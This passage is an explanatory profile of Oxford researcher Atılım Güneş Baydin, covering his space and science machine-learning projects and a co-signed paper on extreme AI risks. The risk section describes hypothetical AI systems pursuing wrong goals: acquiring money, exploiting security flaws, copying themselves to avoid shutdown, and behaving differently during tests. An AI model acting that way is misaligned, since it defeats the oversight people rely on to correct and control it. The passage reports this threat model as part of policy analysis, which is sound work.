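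This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that operators would make better decisions, because Pinto and colleagues did not test the effect on collision risk or manoeuvres. They had also discarded about a fifth of the warnings, including those with missing values or unusually large uncertainties, which operators would still have to handle.

In 2021 *Kessler*, by Acciarini, Pinto and colleagues, released both tools as open-source software. Baydin was the last author of all three papers. The UK Space Agency later provided £250,000 for work with the Surrey Space Centre and Cranfield. PyPI, a software repository, lists a 2023 follow-up paper on large satellite constellations. Anaconda distributes version 1.0.1 of the software, although FDL Europe's project site describes it as in maintenance mode. The project has long outlasted its original research sprint, but this does not show that operators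 use it routinely.

### WorldFloods: mapping floods in orbit

Small, cheap satellites could photograph a disaster area within hours instead of days, but they have little power or bandwidth for sending large images to the ground. In WorldFloods, a neural network on the satellite labels each part of the image as water, land or cloud, and the satellite transmits only the resulting map.

The team trained its networks on images of 119 flood events that disaster-response organisations had verified, and tested them on separate locations. They stored the weights at reduced numerical precision to fit the networks onto a satellite's limited hardware. They originally had ESA's PhiSat-1 satellite in mind and showed on the ground that the software ran efficiently on the same Intel chip that the satellite carried.

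A SpaceX rocket carried WorldFloods into orbit on 30 June 2021 aboard a different spacecraft, as part of the Italian company D-Orbit's Wild Ride mission. According to Baydin's slides, the software processed Sentinel-2 images in orbit. Sentinel-2 is an existing European Earth-observation mission, so this tested the onboard computing but not a complete system that takes its own pictures and alerts rescuers. The launch announcement called it a proof of concept. The main paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2021, with Gonzalo Mateo-Garcia as first author and Baydin as seventh of eight.

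### IonCast: forecasting the ionosphere

The ionosphere is a layer of the upper atmosphere where solar radiation has stripped electrons from atoms. These free electrons disturb radio and satellite-navigation signals, especially during geomagnetic storms. IonCast forecasts the total number of free electrons along a vertical path through the atmosphere above each point on a global map.

*IonCast* (Kelebek, Vergalla and colleagues, 2025) bases its main model on GraphCast, Google's weather-forecasting system. The model transfers the map from a latitude-longitude grid to a mesh around the globe, passes information between neighbouring points, and converts the result back to the grid. Each step predicts the change over the next 15 minutes. The model then uses its prediction as the latest map and repeats the process to forecast up to 12 hours ahead.

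The maps come from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and cover 2010 to 2024. A companion paper, *Connecting the Dots* (Wolniewicz, Mestici and colleagues, 2025), combines them with measurements of the Sun, the solar wind and the Earth's magnetic field. It also catalogues geomagnetic storms so that researchers can keep whole storms out of the training data. Otherwise they might train a model on one part of a storm and test it on another.

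The simplest comparison was persistence, which assumes the latest map will stay the same. In a moderate storm, IonCast's main model beat persistence at almost every forecast length, and its lead grew with time. The team also compared it with the International Reference Ionosphere (IRI), a standard model based on past observations. The table shows the errors in units of 10¹⁶ electrons per square metre.

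| Test period | IRI | IonCast, 1 hour | IonCast, 6 hours | IonCast, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet conditions, April 2018 | 5.32 | 1.34 | 3.44 | 10.89 |
| Moderate storm, September 2015 | 6.24 | 2.36 | 5.72 | 17.14 |
| Severe storm, April 2023 | 16.59 | 5.82 | 13.3 | 36.21 |

IonCast did better than the standard model, the IRI, up to six hours, but at 12 hours its error was about twice as large or more. Kelebek and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect because the IRI is not a forecasting model. Their statement that the main model's error levels off after six hours is also hard to reconcile with their table, where it roughly triples by 12 hours. The evidence is therefore much stronger for short forecasts than for the long ones the paper emphasises.

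Another experiment tested which data helped. With only past electron maps, the average error over 12 hours was 22.4. Adding the positions of the Sun and Moon and a map of the Earth's magnetic field reduced it to 9.2, while using all the data gave 10.7. Much of the task seems to be tracking the electron pattern as the Earth turns beneath the Sun. Training data from active periods also mattered. A model trained only on 2018 to 2020, when the Sun was quiet, had an average error of 63.35 across all the test events, compared with 8.87 for one trained on the full period.

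IonCast was developed at the 2025 NASA Heliolab, the Frontier Development Lab's programme on the Sun and its effects. Baydin is listed last among the 11 authors on the IonCast paper and tenth of 11 on the dataset paper. The team tested IonCast on past events, called the results preliminary, and released the code and data.

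## What is his role at Oxford now, and what has he said about AI risk?

Baydin is a Departmental Lecturer in Machine Learning in Oxford's Department of Computer Science, a Lecturer in Computer Science at Jesus College, and head of the Oxford AI for Science Lab. Departmental lecturers at Oxford teach and do research, usually on fixed-term contracts, and rank below associate professors. On his personal website, Baydin gives "Assistant Professor" as the equivalent title. He teaches computer science to undergraduates and machine learning and artificial intelligence to postgraduates, according to Jesus College.

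His 2020 speaker biography from Applied Machine Learning Days lists him as a postdoctoral researcher. An older copy of *Atılım Güneş Baydin*, a profile by the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML), lists him as a lecturer, and its latest news item dates from October 2021. He therefore probably became a lecturer in 2020 or 2021. He seems to have kept the post since. The University of Oxford's *Atılım Güneş Baydin*, a profile with a 2026 copyright notice, lists the same lectureship and adds a senior research position in Engineering Science. The profile is weak evidence of his role in late 2026 because websites often update copyright notices automatically.

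Sources conflict on two of his other affiliations. His department's profile lists him as a research consultant for Microsoft Research Cambridge, but it refers readers to his personal website for current information, and he lists the consultancy there as a past role. He and the department both list him as a member of OATML, while the newer version of OATML's profile dates his membership from 2020 to 2022. The group is probably the better authority on its members. Baydin's lab still works closely with OATML and offers doctoral students joint supervision with the group. He has also co-organised a workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

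### The Oxford AI for Science Lab

According to the Oxford AI for Science Lab's *General Enquiries*, the lab offers projects to students from undergraduate to doctoral level. The projects cover AI for science, probabilistic programming and differentiable programming (writing programs so that software can compute their derivatives).

In the Sherpa work, Baydin and his colleagues kept the original simulator and trained a network to guide it. Several of the lab's other projects replace a slow simulator with a network that imitates it. Earlier researchers had trained networks to infer an exoplanet's likely atmosphere directly from its spectrum, which was fast but made the posteriors less accurate. Michael Himes, Joseph Harrington and colleagues, including Baydin, instead trained a network to predict the spectrum from the atmosphere's properties, and used it in place of the radiation simulation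 in an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

They tested this on the planet HD 189733 b. According to the abstract published by the Oxford AI4Science Lab, the new posteriors had an average similarity of 0.9925 to those from the full simulation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The calculation ran about nine times as fast on the same processor and 90 to 180 times as fast with a graphics card.

Sergey Shirobokov, Vladislav Belavin and colleagues, again including Baydin, also used imitation to search for the best settings for simulators that software cannot differentiate. They trained a network to imitate the simulator near the current settings, used the network's gradient to choose better settings, and repeated the process there. This found good settings faster than the alternatives when the result depended on only a few combinations of the settings.

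Valentina Salvatelli and colleagues, including Baydin as last author, trained a network to produce extreme-ultraviolet images of the Sun from images at other wavelengths. It could generally reproduce the relationships between wavelengths to within 1 per cent, but it did much worse during solar flares, probably because the training data contained so few of them. This limits its use for space weather, where flares are among the events that matter most.

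Baydin has also worked on projects that don't use simulators. In Kenya, he worked with a team that recorded 8,000 hours of ground vibrations and trained networks to recognise elephants by their footsteps and calls. The networks detected elephants up to 100 metres away with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, adjusted for the unequal numbers of examples.

### Reviews borrowed from spacecraft engineering

Baydin wrote *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* with Alexander Lavin and 13 others, and it appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2022. Spacecraft engineers grade a technology by how far it has progressed from a basic principle to a working part of a mission, and they review it at each stage. The paper adapts this system to machine learning, drawing on its authors' experience in both fields.

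They argued that modern tools make it easy to build and release a machine learning system too quickly. A team may then find that the system is expensive to maintain, that its purpose has drifted, or that people are using it for tasks it wasn't designed for. Staged reviews should catch such problems earlier. The Captcha network's early failures on real images show why this could help.

The framework also gives researchers, engineers and managers a common vocabulary. Lavin and colleagues illustrate the framework with cases from physics research, computer vision and medical diagnosis, and call the approach "proven". These cases can show how to run the reviews, but comparing them with similar projects that had no such reviews would give stronger evidence that the reviews prevent failures.

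### The paper on extreme AI risks

Baydin's clearest public statement on AI risk is a short consensus paper he signed with many well-known researchers. The first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, appeared in October 2023 with 24 authors. *Science* published a revised version with 25 authors, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for a summit on AI safety. The first two authors, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are pioneers of modern neural networks. Philip Torr, Baydin's long-standing collaborator, signed both versions. A Hebrew University of Jerusalem web page lists 232 citations for the *Science* version.

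The paper does not identify who wrote which part, and Baydin's name is in the middle of the author list. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), includes comments from eight of the authors but none from Baydin. He does not discuss AI risk on his website either. The university's *MPLS AI People*, a list of AI researchers in its science division, includes AI safety under Torr's expertise but not Baydin's.

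None of these sources contain an individual statement from Baydin, so only the paper's joint position can be attributed to him. Some of his co-authors went further in the press release. For example, Stuart Russell called it "utterly reckless" to make AI more capable before understanding how to make it safe.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these figures imply about a tenfold annual increase in effective computation. The researchers saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human ability. They wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would surpass people in many critical areas within the current decade or the next.

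They then explained how even a well-meaning developer could build a system that pursues the wrong goals. The reward used in training usually captures only part of what the developer wants, and the training data never covers every situation. A capable system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money, exploit security flaws, or copy itself to other computers so that nobody could shut it down.

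People might also give up control voluntarily. A company or army that checks every AI decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so competition could push both to stop checking. Baydin and his co-authors wrote that, in the worst case, this could lead to human extinction.

They gave no probability for any of these steps. Their case for acting early depends on their judgment that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. A reader who thinks that loss of control is extremely unlikely, or that the proposed rules would be very harmful, could accept each step as possible and still reject the conclusion.

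### What the authors proposed

Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this research to include ways to understand the inner workings of models, make them reliable in unfamiliar situations, and detect dangerous abilities.

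Baydin and his co-authors based their proposals for oversight on a weakness in testing. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds none does not show that the model is safe. The ability might appear in a slightly different setting or after further training, and an advanced model might behave differently during a test. They therefore wanted developers to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Companies in aviation and medical devices already do this. Governments would set the limits on risk and employ experts to check the arguments.

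The *Science* version was more demanding than the preprint in several respects.

| Subject | Preprint, October 2023 | *Science*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Regulators get access before release | Auditors get access from the start of development, including to the model's inner workings |
| Burden of proof | No specific proposal | Developers must make a safety case |
| Rules for more capable models | Safety standards depend on what a model can do | Stricter rules also take effect automatically at set milestones |
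| Exceptionally capable systems | Governments prepare to license or pause development | Governments also prepare to halt deployment and limit the systems' role in society |

The automatic rules were meant to appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, because the strict requirements would never take effect if progress is slow. Both versions also called for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal liability for foreseeable harm, and would spare small, predictable models from heavy regulation.

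The authors also wanted regulators to have much more funding. In its press release, Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

By late 2026, these proposals had partly become law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents, and California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Neither law requires a licence to develop advanced AI or reserves a share of research budgets for safety.

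### Objections and replies

When the preprint came out, TIME reported that its recommendations "do not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in an earlier survey of experts. Bengio told the magazine the aim was to help policymakers, the media and the public understand the risks and some possible remedies. For that purpose, agreement among prominent researchers may matter more than originality, although it adds no new evidence that the risks are real.

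A broader objection comes from an article by Brookings, a US think tank, which accepts that highly intelligent AI could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources. The article is about existential risk in general, but the objection applies to the paper too. Baydin and his co-authors wrote that "this is not a question of either/or", because present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions.

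Their answer works well for measures such as incident reporting, which can reveal discrimination as well as loss of control. It works less well for budgets, because money spent protecting a future model from state-sponsored hackers can't also be spent studying the effects of algorithms that banks or employers use today.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, accused large technology companies of exaggerating existential risk to suppress competition from open-source developers, Business Insider reported. According to VentureBeat, Ng and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considered concerns about this risk overblown. Bengio replied to LeCun that there was "too much uncertainty" and that the stakes were too high.

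The paper partly addresses Ng's worry by aiming its strictest rules at the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. But if an open-source project ever reached that level, requiring a licence or a detailed safety case could still favour established companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and specialists.

The evidence for loss of control is also in dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 paper, reviews the separate parts of such a scenario and finds most of them only weakly plausible. The paper warns that overestimating the danger could divert regulators from more immediate and measurable harms. It also says that weak evidence from current systems does not refute the theory, because the relevant behaviour may emerge only in more capable ones.

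This is close to what Baydin and his co-authors said about the limits of testing. It is a reasonable argument for caution, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, since any reassuring result today can be explained by saying that current systems aren't capable enough. Governments have so far reached different conclusions. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its remit, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
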